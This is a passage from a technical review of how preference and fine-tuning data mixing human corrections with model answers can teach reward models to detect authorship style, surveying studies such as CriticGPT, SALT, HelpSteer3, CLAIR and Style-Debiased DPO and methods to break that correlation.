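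The refusals also differed in content. In the published example, a user asks how to make a harmful computer virus. The human writer apologises, says they can't answer this question for now and invites another one. This reply never mentions viruses, so it would fit any question, whereas the model-written refusal mentions the specific thing being refused. A model trained to prefer a stock apology could easily start giving it to harmless questions, whether a human or a model wrote the apology. To separate the effect of authorship from that of generic content, the developers would have needed human refusals written for each request, or stock refusals written by the model.

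### Whether mixed data teaches two modes

Most developers would mix the contractors' answers with model-written ones. SFT on such a mixture does reward detecting the source, even without preference labels, because knowing who is writing helps to predict the next token. The best possible prediction is a weighted average:

p(next token) = w × p_human(next token) + (1 − w) × p_model(next token)

Here w is the probability that a person is writing, given the prompt and the text so far, and p_model describes the model-written answers in the dataset. Suppose people wrote 10% of the answers. Suppose also that 90% of the human answers and 10% of the model-written ones open without a heading. Then w starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.5 after an opening without a heading. A few more phrases typical of human writing could bring it close to 1.

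A model that learned this perfectly would have two modes, one for human-style answers and one for model-style answers. If the contractors give the right storage times and some of the model-written answers don't, it could say "three or four days" after a plain opening and "two weeks" after a heading. Since 90% of the training answers came from models, it would usually start in the model-style mode. Behaviour learned from recognisably human text may therefore not carry over to the model's own answers.

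No experiment described here tests this with human and model-written answers. Chen and colleagues use two modes to explain forgetting, but their modes represent old knowledge and a new task. They also cite a proposal by Kotha and colleagues that a model seems to forget when it picks the wrong mode for a prompt, and that a well-chosen prompt can restore the lost ability. If the same holds for human corrections, the model might have learned the right answer but not use it by default.

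Models can also learn to treat sources differently during training itself. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking aliases to names, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random six-character tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.

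In a second stage, the model was trained on statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their statements had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size and with how closely the tag tracked reliability. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of statement, so a developer would not have noticed the effect by watching the loss.

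Human style could work like one of these tags, and it is much easier to notice than six random characters. If the human answers in earlier training were reliable, the model might learn more from later corrections because they sound human. If those answers were careless, it might learn less. However, the experiment didn't test human style, and one result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model learns more from statements whose tag has been reliable. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this.

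### The case for human text

People can check the reasoning behind an answer, which an automatic filter often can't. Ren and colleagues sampled up to five answers from Mistral for each training question and kept a correct one if there was one. Training on these answers worked better than training on human solutions in algebra (25.7% against 20.6%), but much worse on commonsense questions (58.6% against 68.0%). Many of the commonsense answers gave the right option for bad reasons, which is easy to do on a multiple-choice test, and the filter let them through.

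Avoiding a stronger model's mistakes seems to matter less, at least in maths. In the 2025 study, an older version of GPT-4 solved only 82.5% of the algebra problems in the training set. Mistral reached 30.1% after training on all of GPT-4's solutions and 29.3% after training on only the correct ones. Scattered errors like these may partly cancel out, but training on more of a model's answers would reinforce an error it makes every time, such as the two-week figure for rice.

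Human answers are also more varied. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably suggested well-known ones such as merge sort, while the human answers that Li and colleagues collected ranged from these to Stooge sort, which is famous for being slow. As that example shows, variety doesn't always make training data better. It is more valuable for questions with many good answers, as in fiction, and the coding tests in these studies give no credit for it.

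The strongest reason to use human text is that it can supply knowledge the model lacks. A model can learn from its own answers only if some of them are right. If it gives the correct storage time 1% of the time, five attempts will include a correct one in about 5% of cases, and a filter like the one used on Mistral would usually drop the question from the training set. The contractor supplies the right figure every time. The model will assign that figure a low probability however the contractor phrases it, so a developer who removed every high-perplexity answer would also remove the corrections the model most needed. One way to limit the improbable text to the words that need correcting is to have the contractor make small edits to the model's own draft instead of rewriting it.

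## Human edits of model answers and how detectable they are

The contractor in the rice example could have changed only "two weeks" to "three or four days" and left the draft's heading and bullet points alone. The chosen answer would then be almost entirely the model's text. With a local edit, the human's writing appears in far fewer places than with a full rewrite, but those are also the only places where the chosen and rejected answers differ.

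### What an edit changes in training

In the earlier SFT example, one token of a 40-token answer contained the correction, eight reflected the contractor's style, and the correction accounted for 8% of the total gradient. If the contractor instead changes one token of the model's own 40-token draft, and the model gives each of the other 39 tokens a probability of 0.9, the correction accounts for about 20%. The other 80% also has less effect on the model, because gradients on text that a model sampled itself roughly average out over many drafts.

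When a preference pair contains a model answer and a human edit of it, most source cues appear in both versions and cancel out. For example, if both versions have bullet points, a reward model can't use them to tell the versions apart. Under DPO, the cancellation is exact up to the first changed word, because until then both answers have the same tokens in the same context. Later words may also match, but they follow different text, so the model may give them slightly different probabilities.

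By the token calculation above, ten changed tokens in each version give about 1 nat of evidence about which version a person edited, compared with 20 nats for two unrelated 200-token answers. But a corrected word can give much more evidence than an average one. If the drafting model gives "three" a probability of 0.01 and contractors would write it 90% of the time, that word alone adds 4.5 nats. If the reward model already encodes how long rice keeps, it can learn from this word to score correct figures higher. Otherwise, it could fit the same label by favouring words that the drafting model was unlikely to write.

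Edits also slow the growth of the weight *b* in the score *a* × quality + *b* × looks human. Suppose rewrites and edits both improve quality by one point, but a rewrite raises "looks human" by 0.8 and an edit by only 0.04. In the first update, *b* grows 80% as fast as *a* on rewrites and 4% as fast on edits. On edits, *b* still grows because the edited version always wins, so authorship still predicts every label. A real reward model might also find a clearer cue, such as one straight quotation mark among the model's curly ones.

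In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), doctors and medical scribes changed about 6% of the tokens when they corrected a model's medical notes. Notes that people had written independently differed from the model's version in about 46% of the tokens.

### Inserted bugs and CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code. The training needed answers with known mistakes, so OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

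McAleese and colleagues called this process tampering. To check that tampering left no obvious traces, they trained discriminators to predict whether a piece of code had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, and performance rose smoothly with model size.

A larger model could do better because it understands the code well enough to find the bug, or because it notices traces of the contractor's style. Tampered code could contain both the bug and these traces, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The small models' difficulty is evidence against consistent differences in spacing or variable names, which even a small model should have learned to spot. Ordinary corrections may be easier to detect than these edits, though, because the contractors were looking for bugs that a model would miss.

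An edit that a discriminator misses may still be detectable. In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

Contractors next ranked four critiques of the code they had just edited, three by models and one made from their own bug descriptions. The human critiques averaged 126 tokens and the model critiques 310, so length alone would often have revealed the source. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did. A reward model trained on these rankings could therefore have predicted them somewhat better by using length to identify the human critique.

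McAleese and colleagues don't report that their reward model became a human detector, and the other results don't settle whether it did. The trained critic wrote more concisely than ChatGPT. Under the same search procedure, its critiques quoted two to five pieces of code on average, depending on the setting, while ChatGPT's quoted four to seven. A reward model that favoured human-looking critiques could have caused this, but so could the contractors' instructions to favour concise critiques without minor complaints.

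The rankings also contained much information about quality. Four critiques make six pairs, and in three of those pairs models wrote both critiques, so the difference between human and model authorship couldn't predict the winner. The trained critic missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching it without the extra training would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who didn't know the source preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A reward for sounding human probably wouldn't produce these results on its own.

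The human edits did teach the critic not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on naturally occurring bugs. It had adapted to the mistakes people insert, which differ from those models make. It could do this without recognising that a person had written anything. Corrections could have a similar effect. If contractors tend to fix some kinds of fault and overlook others, a reward model would learn to look only for the faults they fix.

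Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both kinds of bug, so the edits were still worth collecting. McAleese and colleagues suspect these critics did worse because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when there was no known bug to look for.

### How much of a model's style survives editing

Prose leaves more room for personal style than code does. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested how much of a model's style people can remove by editing. Their 81 participants worked on personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Each wrote two texts unaided and edited four drafts of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini to make them sound like their own writing.

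The researchers compared styles using a model trained to recognise authors, which gives a higher score to texts with more similar styles. For the tasks where participants cared most about personal style, editing raised the average similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to other model-written texts from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the editor's. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled the editor's unaided writing.

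Participants seemed unaware of this, since they rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally true to their style. They had added many contractions but removed only 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes. They also mostly kept words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were much more common in the drafts than in their own writing.

A detector's score can depend on how much of the text a person changed. In one example from Baumler and colleagues, a person's edits to an apology letter amounted to 32% of its words, and the Pangram detector's score fell by 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, from almost certainly AI to almost certainly human. In another, the edits to a set of wedding vows amounted to 9%, and the score didn't change. The doctors' edits to medical notes were smaller than both.

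A few careless words can also have a large effect. One participant added two lines that misspelled "another" and left out the spaces after some commas. These lines raised the draft's similarity to that person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. With the errors corrected, the similarity was only 0.70, so the errors accounted for more than 40% of the increase.

A reward model may be able to tell an edited answer from the draft even if the edited answer still looks machine-written. Training subtracts one version's score from the other's, so the style they share cancels and only the edits affect the difference. In this study, the edits moved the text away from the model's style on average. A detector that labels both versions as AI could still give the edited one a slightly more human score nearly every time. The effect is probably smaller for contractors who only correct facts, because the study's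 participants were trying to change the style.

### Training on the changed words

Ordinary SFT on an edited answer doesn't show the model which words the editor removed. Yao and colleagues developed a method that does, called sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT). It lines up the draft and the edited version using an algorithm that biologists developed to compare proteins, and marks each token as kept, removed or added. In the rice answer, SALT marks "two weeks" as removed, "three or four days" as added, and everything else as kept.

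SALT's stated aims are to make kept and added tokens more likely and removed tokens less likely. The corresponding losses are

loss for a kept or added token = −ln p(token)

loss for a removed token = −ln( 1 − p(token) )

and the total is a weighted sum over both versions. If the model gave "two" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that word is 2.3. If it gave "two" a probability of 0.01, the loss is only 0.01, because the model was unlikely to write the word anyway. Training therefore pushes hardest against the mistakes that the model is most likely to repeat.

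Yao and colleagues tested SALT on edits that doctors and scribes had made during their normal work, without any instructions from the researchers. In one example, the model had written only "chest pain" and the edited note read "Denies chest pain". The training set contained 1,279 short passages, and the model was T5-small, which is tiny by current standards. The table gives a score out of 100 for the word overlap between the model's notes and the reference notes. The older notes came from the data on which the model first learned the task.

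| Training | Edited notes | Older notes |
|---|---|---|
| None on edits | not comparable | 36.1 |
| SFT on the edited notes | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| SFT, with older data mixed in | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| SALT, with older data mixed in | 60.4 | 36.3 |

SALT did better than SFT in each comparison, but the differences were small and the 95% confidence intervals for the edited notes overlapped. Compared with SFT, SALT alone produced 5% fewer of the words that the doctors and scribes had removed, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. The result was better when Yao and colleagues counted only medical terms, as SALT alone then produced 1% fewer of the removed terms and 7% more of the added ones.

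T5-large, trained on the same data, scored slightly lower with SALT alone than with SFT, at 63.5 against 64.3. The drafts came from T5-small, so they were off-policy for T5-large. SALT may work less well when the removed words are another model's mistakes, although mixing in older data reversed the result.

Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using the small language model GPT-2 and treating the edited note as chosen and the draft as rejected. SALT scored 39.4 for word overlap, SFT 38.1, and DPO 37.9 or 37.2, depending on β. They suggest that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft, including the many words the editor kept. This explanation can't apply to words before the first edit, which are the same in both versions and cancel exactly, but it could apply to the words after it.

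Reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which DPO raised the model's score for the edited note more than for the draft, was only 48% or 53%, depending on β. This suggests that DPO found no easy shortcut. With full rewrites, a policy that had learned to recognise the contractors' style should have far higher accuracy. The evidence is weak, however, because GPT-2 is a small model and any note that the doctors left unchanged would count as a miss.

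SALT doesn't account for why an editor changed a word. Yao and colleagues point out that a user may be correcting an error or just following a personal preference, and SALT gives a doctor's favourite phrase as much weight as a corrected dose. The problem is worse when SALT compares a draft with an independently written note, because many of the changed words may be paraphrases. Yao and colleagues filtered such comparisons before training, partly by penalising only runs of two or more changed tokens. The filtering reduced the share of changed tokens from 46% to 19%.

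### Editors that copy their input

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of edits for Nvidia. One group of annotators commented on model-written answers, and a separate group edited the answers to address the comments. The researchers excluded answers that most annotators called "not helpful", because those would have needed a complete rewrite. The final set contained edits of 14,461 answers.

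Editing made coding answers 35% longer on average, probably because the editors added comments and explanations. It made answers in languages other than English about 8% shorter. Length is therefore a possible cue to whether a person edited an answer, although the direction of the change depends on the type of question. A reward model that can distinguish these types could still use length as a cue.

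Wang, Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to make such edits, given a prompt, an answer and the comments. After SFT, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to copy the answer as a shortcut, because human editors keep most of the original tokens and copying therefore gives a low loss on most of the text.

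The model always picked the most probable next token, which may have made this worse. If editors change each sentence independently with a 5% chance, copying is the more probable choice at every sentence, so the model returns the whole answer unchanged. Light edits give the model less of the contractor's style to imitate, but they also make copying the draft a good prediction.

To stop the copying, Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. The chosen answer in each pair was a good human edit. In half the pairs, the rejected answer was a bad human edit that followed the editor's own opinion instead of the comments. In the other half, it was the original, unedited answer.

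Authorship can't predict the label when people made both edits. Length still might, because the bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average and the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the lengths differ because deleting text is easier than writing it. In the pairs with an unchanged answer, the human edit is always preferred, so the reward model could learn to favour any human change. That preference is partly right for a model whose job is to edit, since an editor that changes nothing is useless, but it would make a reward model for ordinary answers a human detector.

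After reinforcement learning, the model no longer returned answers unchanged, but the benchmark results hardly improved. When it edited another Llama model's answers, the score on a set of difficult prompts rose from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. On easier prompts, the score fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

The comments appear to have mattered more for difficult prompts. A version trained on the same edits without the comments scored 84.5 on the difficult prompts, slightly below the 85.0 for unedited answers. On the easier prompts it scored 67.4, well above the 57.6 for unedited answers. Perhaps it learned from the edits alone what a polished answer looks like, but not how to find a particular fault.

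### Reward models trained on professional edits

The LAMP collection contains more extensive edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues originally reported that 18 professional writers had made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The later work on reward models used 1,282 pairs.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that an edit gives clearer feedback than a choice between two separate answers, because those answers may differ in many ways and be equally bad. They also tested whether editing improves a paragraph. Experts generally preferred the writers' edits to a model's edits, and preferred both to the originals. This gives the label "edited is better" some independent support, which it lacks in datasets where nobody compares the two versions.

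When they trained reward models on these pairs, they showed each pair in both orders so that the position of the edited paragraph couldn't predict the label. They trained some of the models on quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. A human detector could learn the average improvement from these scores but couldn't predict which edits had helped most.

Their best reward model chose the better passage in 74% of comparisons on the writing benchmark described earlier, while general-purpose language models and reward models scored close to chance. Part of this advantage could come from recognising human text. In one of the benchmark's five datasets, which has 1,120 of the 4,729 comparisons, every comparison is between a human passage and an AI passage. Pangram's perfect score on such pairs shows that a human detector could get all of these right. If it guessed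 on the other comparisons, it would score about 62% overall.

A test on model-written text is more useful, because human authorship can't affect the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model to find and rewrite weak passages, and had it produce several revisions of each draft. Nine experienced writers compared versions of the text and agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than one point.

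The reward model had therefore learned something these writers valued, but this could include a preference for text that sounds less like a model. In fiction, that preference may improve the writing, since the writers who edited LAMP were removing clichés and other habits of AI prose. In factual answers, it could favour style over accuracy, as in the earlier rice example.

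## Ways to stop authorship from predicting the label

Developers can weaken the link between authorship and the label by changing which texts are preferred, who writes them or how much they differ. Light editing leaves few traces of who made the edit, but the edited answer is still preferred in every comparison. Most of the evidence comes from training on model-written text, so it applies to human corrections only by analogy.

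### When a detectable source is harmless

Recognising the source doesn't help predict the label if human answers win half of their comparisons with model answers, so the two don't have to look alike. If the weight *b* on "human" starts at zero, each human win raises it and each loss lowers it by the same amount, so equal numbers of wins and losses leave it at zero.

Balanced data also corrects an existing bias. If *b* starts at −1, the reward model gives human answers a 27% chance of winning. Each human win pushes *b* up with a strength of 0.73, and each loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.27, so *b* rises towards zero.

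An even split isn't always enough, because a feature can also gain weight by correlating with quality, as Moya and colleagues showed. For authorship, this effect disappears if human answers win by the same margin as model answers do.

The balance must also hold within each topic that the model can recognise, not just across the whole dataset.

### Human-written losing answers and same-source pairs

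A developer can create this balance by adding pairs in which a model's answer beats a human's. With only the ten thousand corrections from the rice example, *b* has no upper limit. If the reward model ignores quality, the first 1,000 added pairs help the most, bringing the best value of *b* down to ln 10, or about 2.3. With 5,000 added pairs it is ln 2, or about 0.7, and with 10,000 it is zero.

Human answers that belong on the rejected side of a pair are hard to find. Contractors who write badly on purpose may make different mistakes from those trying to write well, which would give the reward model a new cue. It is safer to use ordinary human answers that a judge finds worse than a model's, but this requires comparing the two texts, which many correction projects don't do. Nvidia's pairs of good and bad human edits came close to this design, although length still helped to distinguish the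 good edits from the bad ones.

Pairs in which both responses come from the same source are cheaper. Authorship can't predict their labels, but they don't reduce *b* either, so they work best when they replace mixed pairs instead of being added to them.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested such a replacement using models as both sources. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers to 32,000 prompts. In one dataset, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. In another, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer, which always counted as better than Llama's.

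Llama started at 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. DPO on the judged pairs raised the score by 4.0 points at the best checkpoint, while DPO on the fixed-source pairs left even the best checkpoint 5.0 points below the original model. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so the drop seems to have come from contrasting those answers with Llama's, although the fixed-source pairs also hadn't been judged.

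### Human feedback and model revisions

A person who only chooses among a model's answers can't supply a fact that none of them contains. In the rice example, the contractor could instead comment that the figure should be three or four days and have the model revise its draft. The model then writes both versions, even though the fact comes from a person.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this method. A person comments on an answer, the model writes several revisions, and a scoring function picks the one that follows the comment best. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected revisions.

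In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) compared training on human-written summaries with training on a model's revisions of its own summaries. For each of up to 5,000 Reddit posts, an annotator named the most important shortcoming of a model's summary, which the model then revised, and also wrote an ideal summary. GPT-3 did at least as well after training on the revisions as after training on the human summaries, at every amount of data tested. The human summaries were a strong alternative, since evaluators preferred them 72% of the time to the summaries that came with the posts.

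The method also worked for code. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), contractors explained the bugs in a model's programs and also fixed them with as few changes as possible. Training on model-written repairs worked better than training on the contractors' repairs. After training on the model-written repairs, the model solved 10 percentage points more problems on its first attempt than before training, and 14 points more than after training on the benchmark's own solutions, which suggests that those solutions had made it worse. However, the model that wrote the repairs had learned from human repairs, so its repairs may have kept some human style.

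This approach depends on how well the model follows comments. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time. These models are old, but longer comments are also a problem. The code-repair model did worse when a comment covered several bugs. Running each program's tests then removed the failed repairs, but there is no such automatic test for an answer about how long rice can be stored.

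Comments can also be expensive. Contractors took an average of 27 minutes to explain and repair each program and earned $23 per program. At that rate, ten thousand examples would cost $230,000. Pass rates were far lower when a model wrote the comments instead.

Even if one model writes both versions, the revision may be recognisable. Scheurer and colleagues had a model choose among five revisions of each summary. Evaluators preferred the model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, and the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. A developer could therefore get better summaries by always picking the longest revision, but length would then help to predict the label in preference pairs of drafts and revisions.

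### Minimal revisions by a model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tested Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which needs no human comments. Llama wrote a draft, and GPT-4 Turbo improved it while keeping most of it intact. The revision was always the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one.

They trained on these pairs with DPO and with a new loss called APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap between the two answers, so it can make the chosen answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. APO-zero pushes the two answers in opposite directions:

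loss = σ( r(rejected) ) − σ( r(chosen) )

Here *r* is DPO's log-ratio, including the constant β. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints, on two 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard. "Overlap" is the share of all distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both answers.

| Training pairs | Overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
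| GPT-4 Turbo's revision beats Llama's draft (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer beats Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The largest gain, 7.65 points, closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. But this gain depended on the new loss. CLAIR with DPO gained only 0.55 points on the same test, and the judged Llama answers did better than CLAIR on both versions when DPO was used.

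CLAIR leaves the link between source and label in place, because the winning answer in each pair is GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the losing one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that training looked much the same on CLAIR's pairs as on pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, even though the test results were very different. They explain that training exploits any difference between two answers, and that most differences in CLAIR's pairs are real improvements. However, the revisions were less minimal than the name suggests, overlapping with the drafts only slightly more than two separate Llama answers overlapped with each other.

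The main disadvantage of having a model do the rewriting is that it may make unwanted changes. In one published revision, GPT-4 Turbo corrected Llama's count of the Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also added an unrelated remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model that rewrites a contractor's correction might similarly add padding or an error, or remove what the contractor contributed, for example by changing "three or four days" to "about a week". The contractor could check every revision, but that would use up some of the time saved by not writing the answer.

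### One rewriter for both answers

If a model rewrites only the human answers, its style becomes the new sign of a chosen answer. The developer could avoid this by having the same model rewrite both answers in every pair. The policy or a closely related model is a sensible choice, because the reward model will later score text in the policy's style.

None of the studies described here trained a reward model this way, but the SFT results suggest that much depends on the rewriter. GPT-3.5's rewrites of human coding answers were as correct as the originals, whereas most of Mistral's rewrites of human algebra solutions reached the wrong answer. Filtering out the incorrect rewrites would remove many of the problems where human help matters most.

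A shared style also doesn't hide the source completely. In the tests with five chat models, paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly, probably because it kept each author's choice of what to include. Removing that choice too would change the content the developer paid for.

### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs that teach the model to ignore style. Each added pair, called a tie, contains two equally good answers in different styles, and one of them becomes the "chosen" answer at random. If the reward model scores one style *b* points above the other, its average loss on the tie is

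loss = −½ ln σ(b) − ½ ln σ(−b)

The loss is 0.69 when *b* is zero and 1.21 when *b* is 2.2, so training moves *b* towards zero. Because the answers are equally good, the tie does not directly change the weight for quality.

Ties weaken a shortcut but don't remove it. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the ties vary in style as much as the ordinary pairs do. The weight on style is at most 75% of its original size if a quarter of the data are ties, and at most 50% if half are.

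In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% on data where the misleading correlations were reversed. Accuracy on data like the original training set stayed at 92%.

*Selective Tie Learning* shows that some ties are more useful than others. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same score, so the method picks the ties with the largest differences in score. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the number of emojis usually showed which of two answers was safe, the corresponding figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

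Ties were easy to make in that task because a program can delete emojis without changing anything else. No equally simple step turns a contractor's answer into a model's answer of exactly the same quality, and *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties.

Ties also can't correct errors in the developer's best judgement of quality, a limit raised in a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the method. If careful graders overrate plain prose, they may call a plain but slightly wrong answer equal to a correct one with bullet points. Training on that tie would teach the model to ignore a real difference.

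### Style-Debiased DPO

A set of corrections may already contain many ties, because contractors sometimes rewrite drafts that were factually right. Style-Debiased DPO, the method Yamamoto and Kawahara used to reverse style-only pairs, finds and uses them as follows:

1. A judge model scores how well the facts in the rejected answer agree with those in the chosen one, from 0 to 1.
2. If the score is below 0.5, the pair has a factual difference and DPO uses it as usual.
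3. Otherwise, the pair differs only in style, and DPO treats the originally rejected answer as the preferred one.
4. Each reversed pair gets a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of pairs with a factual difference.

Suppose 3,000 of the ten thousand corrections fix a fact and 7,000 change only the style. Each of the 7,000 style-only pairs is reversed and given a weight of 3,000 / 7,000, or about 0.43. The factual corrections then push the policy towards the contractors' style as strongly, in total, as the reversed pairs push it away, so the pressure on style cancels and the pressure towards correct facts remains. The reversed pairs would also provide human-written losing answers without anyone having to write badly.

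Models wrote both answers in the experiments. Style-Debiased DPO raised accuracy on questions about the 265 articles and stories from 56.2% to 59.2% at its best checkpoint, while ordinary DPO reached at most 56.5%. Using only the pairs with factual differences gave 55.8%, so discarding the style-only pairs was not enough. A method that corrects only for length reached 57.3%. The gain from Style-Debiased DPO varied between runs. Its best accuracy averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

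On the test of facts that change over time, the method also improved Qwen3-8B and the small model Gemma4-E2B, while ordinary DPO made both worse. Ordinary DPO hurt Qwen3-8B the most, and 87% of the rejected answers for that model were already correct.

Reversing so many pairs also taught the model not to stop, because the original chosen answers all ended in a similar way and training lowered their probability. Some early models repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit. To fix this, Yamamoto and Kawahara left the end-of-answer token out of the calculation, but 14% of answers still reached the limit at the end of training on the articles and stories.

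The method cancels only the average pressure on style at the start of training. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that it doesn't remove a correlation between style and accuracy. If contractors write more plainly when they fix serious errors, plain prose still predicts accuracy, and the developer has to stop training before the policy relies too heavily on style.

The calculation also assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. This is more plausible when the chosen answers follow one template than when forty contractors wrote them. Ties with random labels don't need this assumption, but they only reduce the effect of the original pressure and don't remove it.

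Reversing a pair that contains a real correction trains the policy towards the error, so mistakes by the judge could be harmful. On the multiple-choice questions, a judge given only the two answers classed about 11% of the rejected ones as wrong, compared with about 33% when the source article and a stricter scoring rule were used. A judge without information on how long rice keeps might likewise class a change from "two weeks" to "three or four days" as stylistic.

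### Counterfactual pairs

A developer can also deliberately add the misleading feature to a losing answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features of model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first created pairs that differed mainly in one feature and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average.

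One study traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn even a weak preference in the labels into a stronger one.

To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer over this new version. In the rice example, the developer would rewrite the wrong draft in two plain sentences, keep the figure of two weeks, and mark it as rejected again. The answer in plain prose would then no longer always be the chosen one.

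This training reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also cut the average gap between how often models and people preferred the answer with the feature from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

For the other two features, the training overcorrected. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and had favored flattery less. In the new pairs, the answer with the added feature was always the rejected one, so the feature still predicted the label, but in the opposite direction. Adding the feature to chosen and rejected answers equally often should avoid this, although Bharadwaj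 and colleagues didn't test it.

### A two-part test

To check for a human detector, a developer can first train a discriminator on single answers labelled only by source, before any preference training, and test it on new prompts. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that there are few source cues to exploit, although a larger discriminator may find more, as happened with CriticGPT. A high AUROC shows only that the reward model could learn the source, so the developer should also count how often each source wins, overall and for each kind of question.

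The second step is to see how much the trained reward model's score changes when a text's style changes but its content doesn't. For comparison, the developer should also change a fact while keeping the style. The earlier reward model for the rice answers, with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 5, would give these scores:

| | Three or four days | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain sentences | 2.5 | 2.0 |
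| Heading and bullet points | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward model prefers the right figure whenever the style is the same, but it depends far too much on style. Changing the style moves the score by 1.5 points, compared with only 0.5 for correcting the figure.

The rewriting itself can distort such a test, because it leaves traces of the model that did it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a model add a feature to an answer, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. Comparing these two rewritten versions is fairer than comparing a rewritten text with an untouched original.

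*Selective Tie Learning* summarises the effect over many pairs as the average squared difference in score. Squaring prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out, but it hides their direction. The ordinary average difference is also worth recording because it shows whether the model tends to score human or model-like style higher. The same test works for DPO if the developer uses the policy's log-ratio as the score.

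A change in score isn't always a fault, because style can affect how useful an answer is. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models' strong preference for lists largely matched people's own. Testers should therefore compare the model's scores with people's choices between the same restyled answers. They also have to check that the rewriter kept the facts, because a change in score caused by an altered fact, such as a storage time, may look like a preference about style.

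## Using a human-versus-model classifier as the training signal

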